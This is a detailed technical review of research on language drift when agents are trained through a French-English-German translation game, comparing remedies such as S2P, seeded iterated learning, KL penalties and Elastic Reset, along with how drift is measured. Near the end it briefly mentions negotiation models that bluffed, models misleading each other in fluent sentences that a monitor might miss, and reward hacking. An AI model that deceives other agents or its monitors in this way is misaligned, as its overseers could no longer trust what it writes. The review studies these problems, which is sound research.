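The last term is how much worse the sender can get at translating talks. It is fifty times larger with a weight of 0.1 than with a weight of 5. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves a related result for language models that reason in text. Training on a fixed distribution of examples keeps their drift below a finite limit, but rewarding only correct answers sets no limit.

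However, the guarantee for S2P covers only the talks. A sender could in principle translate the talks into good English and still write "punk" for "child" in captions. Because a single network translates both, the way it uses English in the talks should mostly carry over to the captions, but the loss doesn't require this.

### Seeded iterated learning

SIL needs no human English after pretraining. Lu and colleagues took the idea for it from Simon Kirby's work on how languages change as each generation learns from the one before. A child hears only a limited sample of the language, a limit Kirby calls the learning bottleneck. As a result, forms that follow a pattern tend to survive, and forms that a learner can't infer from others tend to disappear.

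In the translation game, the procedure works as follows.

1. Copy the current sender and receiver (the students) to create a teacher pair.
2. Train the teachers on the game for 4,000 steps, rewarding only the German.
3. Have the teacher sender translate French captions into English, choosing the most probable token at each position instead of drawing one at random.
4. Train the student sender for 200 steps to reproduce these translations.
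5. Train the student receiver for 300 steps on the game while the student sender stays frozen.
6. Return to step 1 with the updated students.

The student sender never trains on the reward directly. It learns what the teacher discovered about captions by training briefly on the teacher's messages. In 200 steps, the student should pick up a change that appears in many captions, such as a better verb for driving a car, but probably not a meaningless string that the teacher produced once or twice.

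The bottleneck here comes from limiting the number of training steps rather than the number of examples. With 1,024 captions per step, 200 steps are about seven passes through the training captions. Lu and colleagues limited the steps because Kirby's theory assumes a learner that generalises perfectly from few examples, and neural networks do not generalise that well.

They tested the idea in the Lewis game, the artificial language with 25 words. A teacher phase of medium length worked best, because imitation kept interrupting the learning of the task when the phase was too short, and the teacher had already drifted when it was too long. Longer imitation harmed the language only when the student copied the teacher's full probabilities instead of its single best word, although it had been expected to cause harm in both cases by weakening the bottleneck.

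That result suggests that choosing the most probable word filters out some of the drift. Suppose a drifting teacher gives "child" a probability of 60% and "punk" 40%. If it sampled from these probabilities, two in five of its messages would contain "punk". Choosing the most probable word still gives "child" every time, so every label is correct and the student learns nothing about "punk". A student that copied the full probabilities would also copy the drift. If this is right, the teacher phase has to end before "punk" becomes more probable than "child", which would also explain why a long teacher phase did badly.

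On the translation game, SIL (listed as "NIL" in the results table) scored 28.29 in German and 29.40 in English. The German score was the best in the study, 1.2 points above task-only training, and the English score was almost the same as the pretrained sender's 29.39. NLL also improved, while R1 stayed about the same.

The English can change even if the score stays the same. In five of the 20 message sets that Lu and colleagues print in their appendix, the SIL sender uses "data" or a string containing it where the word makes no sense. For a man cooking burgers, it writes "a man doing the datadon a black barbecue". The S2P sender misuses "kind" in a similar way, as in "a man doing the kind on a black barbecue". Both senders seem to have learned to use a filler word where they can't translate the right one. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods remain unstable on rare words.

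SIL also has to keep running, because the quality of the English began to fall as soon as the team switched back to task-only training. So SIL removes drift in each cycle before much can build up, rather than producing a sender that resists it.

When Lu and colleagues restarted the student from the pretrained sender at each cycle, the German soon stopped improving. Starting from an untrained network would be worse, because theoretical work on iterated learning shows that untrained learners can converge on a language unrelated to the original. They therefore let each student continue from the previous one, which preserves both its English and its progress on the task.

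### The failed reproduction of SIL

Noukhovitch and colleagues could not reproduce these results in 2022. Their SIL pair scored 24.3 in German and 27.7 in English. The frozen sender scored higher on both, with 25.1 and 32.6, so training the sender with SIL gave worse results than not training it.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tried SIL again in 2023 with Transformers, after what they describe as extensive tuning and correspondence with its inventors. It again scored below the frozen sender on both measures. Its English BLEU also varied much more between runs than that of task-only training, with a reported spread of 4.4 points compared with 0.3.

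The team identifies a specific failure in Noukhovitch's experiments, where the student never outperformed the teacher it had just imitated. In Lu's experiments, the student usually wrote more probable English than its teacher. SIL depends on the student improving on its teacher, since no other step can remove drift. If each student is instead slightly worse than its teacher, the pair gets worse with every cycle, which is consistent with the low scores.

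It is less clear why the student failed to improve. The 2023 paper attributes this to a difference in the pretrained models but doesn't test that explanation. The descriptions of SIL also differ. Lu's student receiver plays the game with the new student sender and learns from human German captions, whereas both papers by Noukhovitch's team describe a student receiver that imitates the teacher receiver. A receiver trained that way would copy the teacher's mistakes and might not suit the new sender, which could lower the German score. However, the difference may only be loose wording in a brief summary, and even a real difference would not directly explain the damage to the English.

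The gradient estimator could matter too. Lu's teachers learned through the Gumbel estimator, while Noukhovitch's team mainly used REINFORCE, which is noisier. A noisier teacher phase might make "punk" more likely to overtake "child" before the student sees any labels. Swapping the pretrained models between the two codebases would test the team's own explanation, and swapping the estimators would test this one.

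The positive evidence for SIL comes from two papers by largely the same group, using closely related set-ups. The negative evidence comes from a team that included two of SIL's inventors and tried two architectures, so inexperience with the method probably doesn't explain the negative result. SIL probably worked in the original set-up, where the gain was large and consistent over five runs, but it evidently depends on some condition that nobody has identified.

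### The late collapse of S2P

The S2P scores in the first table don't reflect the sudden collapse of the English after about 150,000 steps. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, a larger weight on the talks delayed this collapse but lowered the German score. The main text concludes that a larger weight only delays the collapse, but a caption in the appendix says it might prevent it.

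The paper proposes combining the two methods as supervised seeded iterated learning (SSIL). The cycle is the same as in SIL, except that the teacher trains with the S2P loss, so it learns from human translations of talks while it plays the game. Human English therefore enters every cycle, while the student still has only one training goal, which is to imitate the teacher.

SSIL reached about the same German score as S2P and SIL, finished with the highest English BLEU of the three, and did not collapse within 200,000 steps. The paper shows these results only as curves. A run took 24 hours for SSIL and S2P, and 18 for SIL.

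The human translations help only when they are added at the right stage of training. The group also tried adding them to the sentences that the student imitates, while the teacher trained on the game alone. This version was unstable and very sensitive to the proportion of human text, and even its best setting did worse than SSIL. The paper suggests that mixing two kinds of English disrupts the imitation step, which relies on the student picking up regular patterns.

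SSIL also tests the paper's explanation for the collapse, that the mismatch between talks and captions makes the two gradients oppose each other. Under SSIL, the gradients did not come to oppose each other as they had under S2P, and the English held up. The paper presents this as evidence for its hypothesis.

But the SSIL teacher trains on the same talks and captions with the same two losses. The difference between the datasets can't be enough to cause the conflict, or SSIL would have it too. Something that builds up over a long, uninterrupted run must contribute, and drift is an obvious candidate. Once the pair has settled on "punk" for "child", an update that restores "child" makes the German worse. In that case the opposing gradients would be a symptom of drift, and SSIL would avoid them because its imitation step removes the drift early.

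Noukhovitch's team did not include SSIL in either comparison. Since SSIL contains the SIL cycle, it might have the same unexplained problem in their set-up.

### Two directions of KL divergence

S2P and the language-model reward look like unrelated methods, but Lu and colleagues show that they are closely connected. Both reduce a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The measure is not symmetric. If *P* is the sender's distribution over English sentences and *Q* is a reference distribution, then

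KL(*P*‖*Q*) = −*H*(*P*) − E_P[log *Q*]

KL(*Q*‖*P*) = −*H*(*Q*) − E_Q[log *P*]

Here *H* is entropy, E_P is an average over sentences that the sender writes, and E_Q is an average over sentences from the reference.

Training can't change *H*(*Q*), so reducing KL(*Q*‖*P*) means making the reference sentences more probable under the sender. If the reference sentences are human translations, this is the extra loss in S2P. Reducing KL(*P*‖*Q*) means raising log *Q* for the sender's messages, which is the language-model reward, and raising the sender's entropy *H*(*P*).

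The two directions penalise different faults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in some context people use "child" and "kid" equally often and "punk" 0.1% of the time. One sender writes "child" 99.8% of the time and the other two words 0.1% each. Another writes "child" and "kid" 40% each and "punk" 20%.

| Sender | KL(*P*‖*Q*), as in the language-model reward | KL(*Q*‖*P*), as in S2P |
|---|---|---|
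| nearly always "child" | 0.68 | 2.76 |
| "punk" one time in five | 0.88 | 0.22 |

S2P mostly penalises a sender for losing a word that people use, and only lightly for adding a code word. The other direction penalises the code word more. Someone reading the messages would also mind the code word more, since a sender that never writes "kid" is still easy to understand.

S2P nevertheless protected the English better in the 2020 experiments, probably because the two methods also use different references. S2P's reference is a human translation of a particular French sentence, while the language model doesn't receive the French and can only score how ordinary the English is. Comparing the two methods therefore doesn't show which direction of KL is better.

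The missing French also helps explain why the full penalty KL(*P*‖*Q*) did harm in the 2020 test until Lu and colleagues removed the entropy term *H*(*P*). They attribute the harm to the extra exploration that entropy encourages.

A second reason, which follows from the formula, is that the full penalty is smallest when the sender matches the caption model's probabilities regardless of the French. After the word "a", a caption model spreads its probability over "man", "woman", "dog" and many other words. A sender that does the same has stopped translating and is writing captions at random. Without the entropy term, the penalty still favours common words, but it doesn't penalise the sender for concentrating its probability on one word, such as "dog" when the French is "chien". A reference model that also took the French as input would avoid the problem, because it too would put nearly all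 its probability on "dog".

### A penalty toward a moving average

The 2022 method of Noukhovitch and colleagues has such a reference, an averaged copy of the sender itself. If θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the sender and θ̄ for those in the copy, each training step updates the copy by

θ̄ ← (1 − η) θ + η θ̄

with η slightly below 1, so the copy follows the sender with a delay. When the sender writes a message, the training procedure compares its probabilities for each token with the copy's and adds the KL divergence between them to the loss.

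A penalty toward a moving average of the sender mainly limits how fast its English can change, whereas a penalty toward the original pretrained sender would limit how far it can change. If one unlucky batch makes "teaching" more probable as a translation of "homme", the averaged copy still gives "man" a higher probability, and the penalty pulls the sender back. If many batches make "drives" more probable relative to "conducted", the copy gradually shifts toward "drives" too. The moving-average penalty fits the team's view that drift comes from noisy optimisation, but it would protect less against a slow, steady push away from English.

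With this penalty, the sender kept its English BLEU of 32.6, and German BLEU reached 29.8, half a point below task-only training. The runs lasted only 40,000 updates, so they don't show whether the method would collapse over 200,000 steps, as S2P did.

The team calls the method the best of those it compared because it has the highest sum of the two scores. However, the language-model reward gave slightly better German (30.2), and S2P gave slightly better English (32.9). Each alternative also has a weight that trades one score against the other, and the table reports only one setting of each.

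A more informative comparison would penalise the sender for diverging from its pretrained version, as is standard when fine-tuning language models. In the 2023 game experiments, Noukhovitch and colleagues simulated this penalty with a separate language model trained on the English side of the TED talks. With Transformers, the penalty recovered only 1.2 of the 6.6 English points that task-only training lost. But the separate model had no access to the French and was trained on talks rather than captions, so the result is weak evidence of how well a pretrained translator would have done in the same role.

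### Elastic Reset

The same 2023 paper introduces Elastic Reset, which periodically resets the sender to the averaged copy. The team used the following procedure for the translation game.

1. Start with a sender and an averaged copy that are both identical to the pretrained sender.
2. Train on the game with REINFORCE and a very small KL penalty, updating the average after every step with η = 0.99.
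3. After 23,000 steps, replace the sender with its averaged copy.
4. At the same time, replace the averaged copy with the pretrained sender.
5. Continue training, and reset again after another 23,000 steps.

With Transformers, Elastic Reset scored 32.9 in German (33.0 in an appendix table) and 36.3 in English. Its German score was 0.3 points below that of task-only training, and its English did not deteriorate. With LSTMs, it scored 30.0 in German and 32.6 in English, almost the same as the previous year's moving-average penalty. In the learning curves, the English score jumps back up at the first reset, while the German score dips and recovers within 5,000 steps.

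The timing of the final measurement somewhat favours Elastic Reset. The second reset comes at step 46,000 and the measurement at step 50,000, so the sender has had only 4,000 steps to drift again, while the task-only sender has had 50,000. The team's plot of the whole trade-off is better evidence. It shows that at every German score Elastic Reset reached, its English was at least as good as the other methods'.

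The return to the pretrained sender in step 4 probably contributes nothing on this game. With η = 0.99, a version of the sender from 500 steps earlier has a weight of less than 1% in the average. By the next reset, 23,000 steps later, the pretrained sender's share has shrunk to 0.99 to the power of 23,000, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰. When the team left out step 4, the scores were 32.9 and 36.3, the same within the noise as with it.

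If the paper describes the updates correctly, the first reset returns the sender to an average over roughly the last few hundred steps, not to something close to the pretrained model. The team's view that drift is largely noise gets its best support from how much English this small step back restores. The sender's parameters may wander around a point that still produces good English, and averaging them brings the sender closer to that point. Alternatively, the code may have updated the average less often than the paper says, and then the copy would have retained more of the original sender.

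Resetting the sender directly to its pretrained version worked less well, scoring 32.5 in German and 33.3 in English. The lower English score is surprising, because this reset removes all of the sender's drift. The cause may be the receiver, which is not reset. In 2022 the team found that receivers still translated human English well after the game, even though they had also learned to read the sender's altered messages. A receiver that can read both puts less pressure on a newly reset sender to keep to ordinary English. An averaged sender already suits the current receiver and has less to relearn, so it may change less after the reset. Resetting both models together would test this explanation.

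Elastic Reset is also sensitive to the interval between resets, which the team lists as a limitation. They set the interval by looking for the point where the model seemed to overfit. In the translation game, researchers can find that point by tracking English BLEU on the validation captions. Without human English references, it would be harder to know when to reset.

### Later use of the game

No study from 2024 to October 2026 appears to have used the translation game, at least among preprints. Research on resets has continued with other tasks. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies a method that periodically changes the reference model in a KL penalty, and tests it on summarisation. Sullivan and Koller cite earlier experiments in which agents developed new word meanings during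 referential games, but they don't discuss the translation game. The disagreement over SIL therefore hasn't changed since the 2023 paper.

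## Which changes in the messages do the measures catch, and which do they miss?

English BLEU, NLL and R1 are averages over about a thousand captions, so some kinds of damage to the English barely change them. For example, the 2019 sender wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions whose reference contains "child", which is about 1.5% of all 1,014 development captions. If a wrong word lowers a caption's BLEU score by about a third, BLEU for the whole set falls by about 0.1 points, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.67. R1 could fall by at most 1.5 points, and NLL would rise by around 0.01.

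The same sender described a toddler eating a snack at a table as "a punk sits sitting sitting next next a airline". The receiver translated this as "ein kind sitzt an einem tisch und liest ein buch" (a child sits at a table and reads a book). "Punk" was apparently a private word for a child, and the receiver probably got "kind" from it, since many more captions describe men and women than children. The message doesn't mention a book, so the receiver must have guessed a plausible activity for a child at a table.

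### Repetition, word order and invented words

Repetition is the easiest change to count. Based on Lee and colleagues' token counts for the Multi30k development captions, a human caption averages about 13 tokens, of which roughly one repeats an earlier token. The pretrained sender repeated about two tokens per message and the task-only sender about five. The length cap kept the task-only sender's messages from being much longer than the human captions, so the repeated words replaced other words.

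Some of the messages also follow French word order. For a French sentence about a football player in red and white talking to a coach, the 2019 task-only sender wrote "a player football american football american and red talking talking a coach", which follows the French "joueur de football américain". In Lu and colleagues' samples, the task-only sender wrote "a man jacket green smiles" and "a group of officers scottish". Neither paper discusses this pattern. Translating word by word may be easier for the sender, since the receiver can put the words in order when it writes the German.

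The task-only football message also includes the word "american", which the human English caption leaves out. Its receiver produced "footballspieler", the right sport, although it also turned the coach into another player. The message from the sender that Lee and colleagues trained with both added rewards is in better English, but like the human caption it has only "a football player", and its receiver produced "fußballspieler", which means a soccer player. English BLEU counts "american" as an error because the word isn't in the reference.

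Lu and colleagues describe invented words like "acacgame" as random pairings of subword pieces, which the sender produces when it meets a rare word, but the samples look a little more regular than that. "Acacgame", "cfighting", "yedegirl", "chearts" and "gmeadow" all end in a sensible English word with meaningless pieces in front of it. In two of these, the pieces replace a modifier, since "acacgame" refers to a boxing match and "yedegirl" to a blond girl. The pretrained sender couldn't translate "boxing" either and wrote "headaching game". Some of the invented words therefore seem to appear where the sender hadn't learned the right word from the TED talks, and the game only changed what it wrote instead.

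### Which words disappear

Lee and colleagues also measured word recall, which is how often the sender produces a word that occurs in the human English translation. They reported it by part of speech for three senders: one trained on the task alone, one with the language-model reward, and one with both the language-model and grounding rewards.

| Recall of words in the human translation | "to" | full stops | determiners | nouns | verbs | adjectives | adverbs |
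|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| task-only | 22% | 36% | 57% | 38% | 17% | 32% | 26% |
| language-model reward | 55% | 84% | 72% | 39% | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| both rewards | 62% | 88% | 74% | 43% | 26% | 33% | 29% |

The language-model reward restored function words and punctuation but almost no content words. Recall rose by 48 points for full stops but by only one point each for nouns and verbs, and it fell by 11 points for adjectives. This suggests that much of the English BLEU the reward recovered came from articles, prepositions and full stops. These tokens appear in a large share of n-grams, so restoring them creates many matches even if the message is no more informative.

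The fall in adjectives also fits the example in which the language-model reward caused the message to lose the colour of the old man's jacket. When Lee and colleagues added the grounding reward, adjective recall went back up to 33%, and verb recall rose by eight points. These gains are better evidence that pictures help preserve meaning than the one or two points of English BLEU that grounding added.

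The recall figures have some weaknesses, though. Lee and colleagues computed them on the TED talks, not on the captions used in the game. A low score may partly mean that a sender stopped using words that the game didn't require. For example, "to" is probably much rarer in captions than in talks. The table has no row for the pretrained sender, so it doesn't show how much the game reduced recall. Recall also requires an exact match, which penalises synonyms. Lee and colleagues don't report the spread between runs or say which language model they used for this analysis.

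Testing on talks has the advantage that the game gives the sender no practice at translating them, so better caption vocabulary can't hide a loss as it can in English BLEU on captions.

### Vocabulary and frequency

A simple vocabulary count misses the repetition in the drifted, task-only sender's messages. Across the development captions, this sender used 3,197 different tokens, more than the 3,046 in the human captions and the 2,867 used by the pretrained sender. But each of its messages contained only about nine different tokens, compared with about twelve in a human caption.

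Lee and colleagues also plotted how often each sender used frequent and rare tokens. The task-only sender used the most frequent tokens much less than people do, possibly because words like "the" do little to distinguish one caption from another. The language-model reward made the sender overuse frequent tokens. It also reduced the sender's vocabulary to 2,438 tokens, 15% below the pretrained sender's. English BLEU doesn't show this loss directly.

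Lee and colleagues say that the sender trained with both rewards best preserves the original token frequencies. That may be true of the frequency curves and the amount of repetition, but not of vocabulary size. This sender has a vocabulary of 2,550 tokens, 317 fewer than the pretrained sender, while the task-only sender has 330 more than the pretrained sender, so both moved about equally far from the original size.

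The language-model reward also produced too many quotation marks. They are the second most frequent token in this sender's messages, but near the bottom of the top twenty in the human English. Lee and colleagues explain that quotation marks are common in many of the texts used to train language models but rare in Multi30k.

The extra marks may also be padding. The message about the old man is thirteen tokens long both with task-only training and with the language-model reward. With task-only training it ends in six copies of "table", and with the reward it ends in a full stop and two quotation marks. A language model trained on text full of quotations would give these marks a fairly high probability, so NLL from the same model would be a poor way to detect them.

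### Where the measures disagree

Lu and colleagues report English BLEU, R1 and NLL for the same senders, so the three can be compared. The rows below are in order of English BLEU.

| Sender, 2020 | English BLEU | R1 | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| task-only, no length cap | 14.5 | 9.7% | 5.33 |
| S2P, weight 0.1 | 19.16 | 13.6% | 4.05 |
| task-only, length cap | 23.41 | 18.9% | 5.04 |
| pretrained | 29.39 | 21.9% | 2.49 |
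| SIL | 29.40 | 21.7% | 2.15 |
| S2P, weight 1 | 29.73 | 23.7% | 2.59 |
| S2P, weight 5 | 30.84 | 23.5% | 2.51 |

Lu and colleagues observe that R1 and NLL get worse when English BLEU falls, which is true of the large differences. R1 follows English BLEU much more closely than NLL does. It ranks the seven senders in almost the same order as English BLEU, with two neighbouring pairs swapped by 0.2 points each. Lu and colleagues introduced R1 to measure semantic drift separately, but in these runs it adds little to English BLEU.

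The measures differ most on the length-capped sender. It did better than S2P with a weight of 0.1 on English BLEU and R1 but much worse on NLL, which was nearly as bad as without the cap.

Padding explains part of the disagreement. NLL is an average per token, so adding tokens changes it only if they are more or less probable than the rest. If we again assume that the uncapped messages consist of 13 ordinary tokens and seven of padding, and that the first 13 resemble the capped messages, the padding would need an average NLL of about 5.9 to raise the overall average from 5.04 to 5.33. That isn't far above the ordinary tokens' average, so removing the padding hardly improves the NLL.

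Padding could also lower R1 without any loss of meaning. The ranker reads a message from beginning to end and was trained on human captions, which don't end in rows of full stops, so a long row could distort its summary of an otherwise usable message. If so, some of the rise in R1 from 9.7% to 18.9% under the cap comes from less padding rather than better descriptions. Researchers could check this by deleting the trailing full stops from the uncapped messages and scoring them again.

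A few bizarre tokens would be enough to explain how the capped sender could have a fairly good English BLEU and a very bad NLL. If ten of a message's 13 tokens were as ordinary as the pretrained sender's, the other three would each need a probability of roughly one in a million to bring the average NLL to 5.04. Pieces of an invented word could be that improbable. A wrong token lowers BLEU only through the n-grams that contain it, but there is no limit to how much it can raise NLL. So the capped sender may have written mostly recognisable English with an occasional "acacgame", but Lu and colleagues published neither samples nor human judgements of its messages.

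### More ordinary English without more meaning

SIL is the other case where the measures give conflicting results. It improved NLL from 2.49 to 2.15, but R1 barely changed, going from 21.9% to 21.7%. Its messages became more typical of English captions but no easier to match to the right picture.

The caption about the boxing match shows how this can happen. The pretrained sender produced "fight in a headaching game", the task-only sender "cfighting in a acacgame", S2P "fighting in a kind of a kind", and SIL "fighting in a game". SIL's version is the most natural English of the four and probably has the lowest NLL, but it omits the boxing. None of the four messages identified the sport, unless the receiver had learned to translate "acac" as "boxing".

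NLL is also an average over messages, so it can improve while a few messages get worse. SIL has the best NLL in the table even though it sometimes breaks down on rare words. For a child eating a heart-shaped lollipop, its message began "a big plan of a child eating a blue datadof the datadof the datadof". Its other messages must be ordinary enough to offset such failures.

SIL did much worse than S2P on RealNLL, which measures how probable the human captions are under the sender. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* interprets this as a weaker ability to model human language, and suggests that SIL's output "may not correlate well with human sentences". The first conclusion follows from what RealNLL measures, but the second is doubtful because SIL's English BLEU in the 2020 results was almost the same as S2P's at a weight of 1.

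Overconfidence could explain the difference. SIL trains the student on the teacher's single most probable word, so the student learns to put nearly all its probability on that word. Suppose the pretrained sender gives "nice" a probability of 60% and "cute" 30%, and after SIL these become 95% and 2%. If the human wrote "cute", the negative log-likelihood of that word rises by log 15, or 2.7. But "nice" is still the most probable word, so the sender's best guess doesn't change. A poor RealNLL may therefore reflect the loss of alternative wordings more than a decline in the messages.

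### Why English BLEU can rise during the game

A fall in English BLEU is the usual sign of drift, but the score can also end above its starting value. S2P raised it from 29.39 to 30.84 with a weight of 5, and from 32.6 to 32.9 in the 2022 study by Noukhovitch and colleagues. The sender already wrote in English before the game, so these gains must come from better translation of captions.

The pretrained sender described a blond girl holding a sandwich as "a little girl who is a sandwich" and said that men in blue uniforms were wearing black ones. After task-only training, it wrote "a yedegirl holding a sandwich" and got the blue uniforms right. The new sandwich message corrects the verb but contains an invented word, so the same training could have made it both better and worse.

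English BLEU combines the two effects into one number, so a method might preserve the score despite a good deal of drift, and a small fall in the score might hide a larger fall due to drift.

Even an exact measure of language can improve overall while some words drift. In the Lewis game, Lu and colleagues could count every correct word. The pretrained sender began with a language score of around 65%, and task-only training raised that score on new objects. But the task score ended even higher, which means that the receiver identified some properties correctly from the wrong words.

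A better reference point would be the English BLEU score of a sender with the same design, trained directly on human French–English captions. This would show how high a sender without drift could score, much as the direct French–German model does for German. Neither the 2019 study nor the later papers by Lu's and Noukhovitch's teams report such a score.

The trade-off plot that Noukhovitch and colleagues proposed in 2023 also uses English BLEU to represent drift, so it doesn't separate drift from adaptation either.

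### What human readers preferred

Only Lu and colleagues checked the measures against human judgement. Their 22 participants compared captions from five sources: the pretrained sender, the task-only sender, S2P, SIL and the human caption. In about 315 comparisons, participants saw the French and chose the better translation. In about 638 others, they chose the better English without seeing the French.

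| Preference | French shown | French hidden |
|---|---|---|
| pretrained over task-only | 75% | 84% |
| S2P over task-only | 84% | 88% |
| SIL over task-only | 88% | 86% |
| S2P over pretrained | 60% | 31% |
| SIL over pretrained | 60% | 41% |
| SIL over S2P | 63% | 62% |
| human over SIL | 77% | 98% |

Participants preferred every alternative to the task-only sender's messages, with p-values below 0.01. They never chose its message over the human caption when they could see the French, and did so only 2% of the time when they couldn't. People can therefore notice large drift, which the automatic measures also detect.

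The differences among the pretrained sender, S2P and SIL are harder to interpret. Five sources make ten pairings, so each pairing received only about 32 judgements with the French and 64 without. With 32 judgements, a preference has to reach about 70% to be statistically significant. With the French shown, the three comparisons have p-values between 0.15 and 0.21. Without the French, the p-value is 0.08 for SIL against the pretrained sender and 0.06 for SIL against S2P. The 69% preference for the pretrained sender over S2P is probably real, because with about 64 judgements it would give a p-value of around 0.004.

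Participants tended to prefer S2P and SIL to the pretrained sender when they saw the French, and the pretrained sender when they didn't. This change between the two tasks is more informative than most of the single comparisons. If we pool the two methods and assume each pairing was equally common, the pretrained sender won about 40% of comparisons when participants saw the French and 64% when they didn't. The difference is about three standard errors, but the judgements aren't fully independent, because 22 people made them all.

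Lu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the pretrained sender's tendency to write grammatical sentences that translate the French badly. "A little girl who is a sandwich" is grammatical, and a reader has to know the French to be sure that it is wrong. S2P and SIL were trained on captions, which seems to have improved their accuracy but made their grammar somewhat worse.

The result without the French is also weak evidence against NLL as a measure of fluency. SIL had a better NLL than the pretrained sender, but people preferred the pretrained sender's English 59% of the time. One would expect a difference in this direction if the caption-trained language model's scores depend more on typical caption phrasing than on good grammar. SIL did beat S2P on both NLL and human preference.

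Methods that kept English BLEU stable can still make small errors in meaning. For a woman playing "her violin", both S2P and SIL wrote "his violin". French uses "son" for both, so the sender has to work out the pronoun from the woman earlier in the sentence, which the pretrained sender did correctly. A person would notice the error at once, but it removes only a few n-gram matches from BLEU and would rarely change which picture is ranked first for R1.

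### Receiver drift

All of these measures concern the sender, because researchers usually worry about whether people can still understand its messages. In 2022, Noukhovitch and colleagues pointed out that people might use the receiver instead, for example in a system that books flights from requests in natural language. For such a system, whether the receiver still understands people matters more than whether the sender writes good English.

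To measure receiver drift, they gave the receiver the human English captions in place of the sender's messages and computed BLEU on its German output. A drop in this score during the game would mean the receiver had become worse at translating human English. They found that receivers generally didn't drift under any of the methods. The receiver trained only on the task did as well as the one from their moving-average method, and both did better than the receiver trained with a frozen sender. They present these results as curves, without exact figures.

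The receiver whose sender improves on captions has an advantage over the frozen-sender receiver, even though a frozen sender can't drift. A frozen sender keeps making the same mistakes, so its receiver has to learn, for example, to produce a description of a girl holding a sandwich from a message that says the girl is a sandwich. The improving sender's messages are closer to what people write, so they are better practice for human captions.

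The receiver should drift less than the sender. A sender has to choose one word for each place in a message, so using "punk" more often means using "child" less. A receiver can learn that "punk" means "kind" without forgetting that "child" does too. The new usage conflicts with the old only when the code word already had a meaning, and an invented string like "acacgame" had none.

However, the 2022 experiment was an easy test. English BLEU fell by only 2.6 points under task-only training, so the receivers still got mostly English messages. Neither Lee and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues reported receiver BLEU for their more heavily drifted pairs. Receiver BLEU has the same weakness as English BLEU, because improvement at German captions can hide some loss in the receiver's understanding of English.

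If the finding holds for heavier drift, drift mainly harms people who read the sender's messages, for example to check the English or act on it. Someone who writes to the receiver would usually be understood. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that training of this kind can be effective "unencumbered by language drift", but this conclusion applies only to a system that doesn't also have to answer in English.

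The receiver could mistranslate particular words even for a person who only writes to it. The 2019 receiver that learned to translate "punk" as "kind" might turn a human caption about a punk with green hair into one about a child. Such captions are rare, so the average score would barely change. The problem would show up in a test on human sentences that use the sender's code words in their ordinary sense.

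## Do the findings carry over to other tasks and to present-day language models?

Lee and colleagues end their 2019 paper by calling the findings "generally applicable to policy gradient fine-tuning of generative language models". They trained the sender with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method, but all their experiments used the translation game, so this was a prediction. Later work supports only part of it. In a 2026 study, two of three small language models wrote less readable reasoning when rewarded only for the final answer than when trained on human solutions. It isn't known whether the size of the drift carries over, and the grounding reward seems never to have been tested on a large language model.

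The prediction is too narrow because Lu and colleagues' senders drifted without a policy gradient. It is also too broad, because policy-gradient fine-tuning often rewards the text that a model writes, whereas the game rewards how well a second model translates that text into German. In Lee and colleagues' example of a future use, a chit-chat agent trained to be engaging, the agent would be rewarded for its own sentences.

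### What the game leaves out

The sender writes one message and gets no reply. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* describes games in which the receiver can ask for more information, but notes that recent work mostly uses one-shot messages. Without replies, the translation game can't show how conventions change during a conversation, such as two models shortening "the man in the black jacket" to "jacket" after a few turns. Replies might also slow drift, because if the receiver could ask what "punk" means, the sender would have a reason to go back to "child".

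The French caption fixes what the sender has to express, so we can tell that "a old man in a jacket" leaves out a colour. A model solving a maths problem has no such source text. If a step is missing from what it writes, nobody can tell from the text alone whether the model skipped the step or just didn't write it down.

Captions are also concrete, with little negation or change of tense, and so short that one mistake has little room to affect the next.

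In the translation game, both models earn the same reward, so the sender never gains by misleading the receiver. Negotiators can gain by misleading each other, as the 2017 negotiation models did by bluffing. A bluff can be good English, and a language model would then give it a normal NLL. The translation game can't show models misleading each other with correct sentences, which may matter more than odd grammar to someone monitoring a model.

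The human English captions are the hardest feature of the game to reproduce in other tasks. Most tasks have no reference for each message, so a swap of "man" and "woman", which would lower English BLEU in this game, could go unnoticed.

### The same game with Transformers

In the most direct repetition, in 2022, Noukhovitch and colleagues changed only the network, replacing their LSTMs with six-layer Transformers. They published the results as curves and describe them as similar to the LSTM results. S2P and the language-model reward still traded one score against the other, SIL still failed, and the moving-average penalty still had the highest sum of the two scores.

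The amount of drift varied more across models than the behaviour of the remedies did, with the team's 2023 Transformers losing about two and a half times as much English BLEU as the 2022 LSTMs. All these models had learned to translate from TED talks alone, whereas a present-day language model trains on vastly more English before any reinforcement learning. Jacob and colleagues' small-game result suggests that this extra training should make common words more stable, but the Transformer runs can't test that.

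### Film reviews and technical answers

In 2023, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried their method, Elastic Reset, on two tasks outside translation. The method periodically resets the model to an average of its recent versions.

One experiment used GPT-2, a 117-million-parameter language model already trained on film reviews. It had to complete the beginning of a review as positively as possible, and a separate classifier scored the sentiment from 0 to 1. Another experiment used LLaMA-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, to answer technical questions from the website StackExchange. The reward came from a model trained to predict which of two answers had received more votes from users.

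The comparison method on both tasks was PPO with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. PPO is a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update.

| | Reviews: sentiment | Reviews: perplexity | Answers: reward gain | Answers: perplexity | Coding problems solved at first try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reinforcement learning | 0.489 | 32.45 | 0 | 4.43 | 11.0% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.596 | 33.45 | 0.81 | 4.62 | 7.8% |
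| Elastic Reset | 0.611 | 33.32 | 0.96 | 4.57 | 11.0% |

Perplexity here measures how well the trained model predicts text written by people, so it is related to RealNLL. It rose only slightly on both tasks. Under PPO, the increase was 0.03 per token for the reviews and 0.04 for the answers, in the units of RealNLL. These figures don't show what training on the reward alone would do, because PPO's KL penalty was already limiting language drift. They also don't show whether the generated reviews and answers were still good English, since a model can predict human sentences well and still write strange ones.

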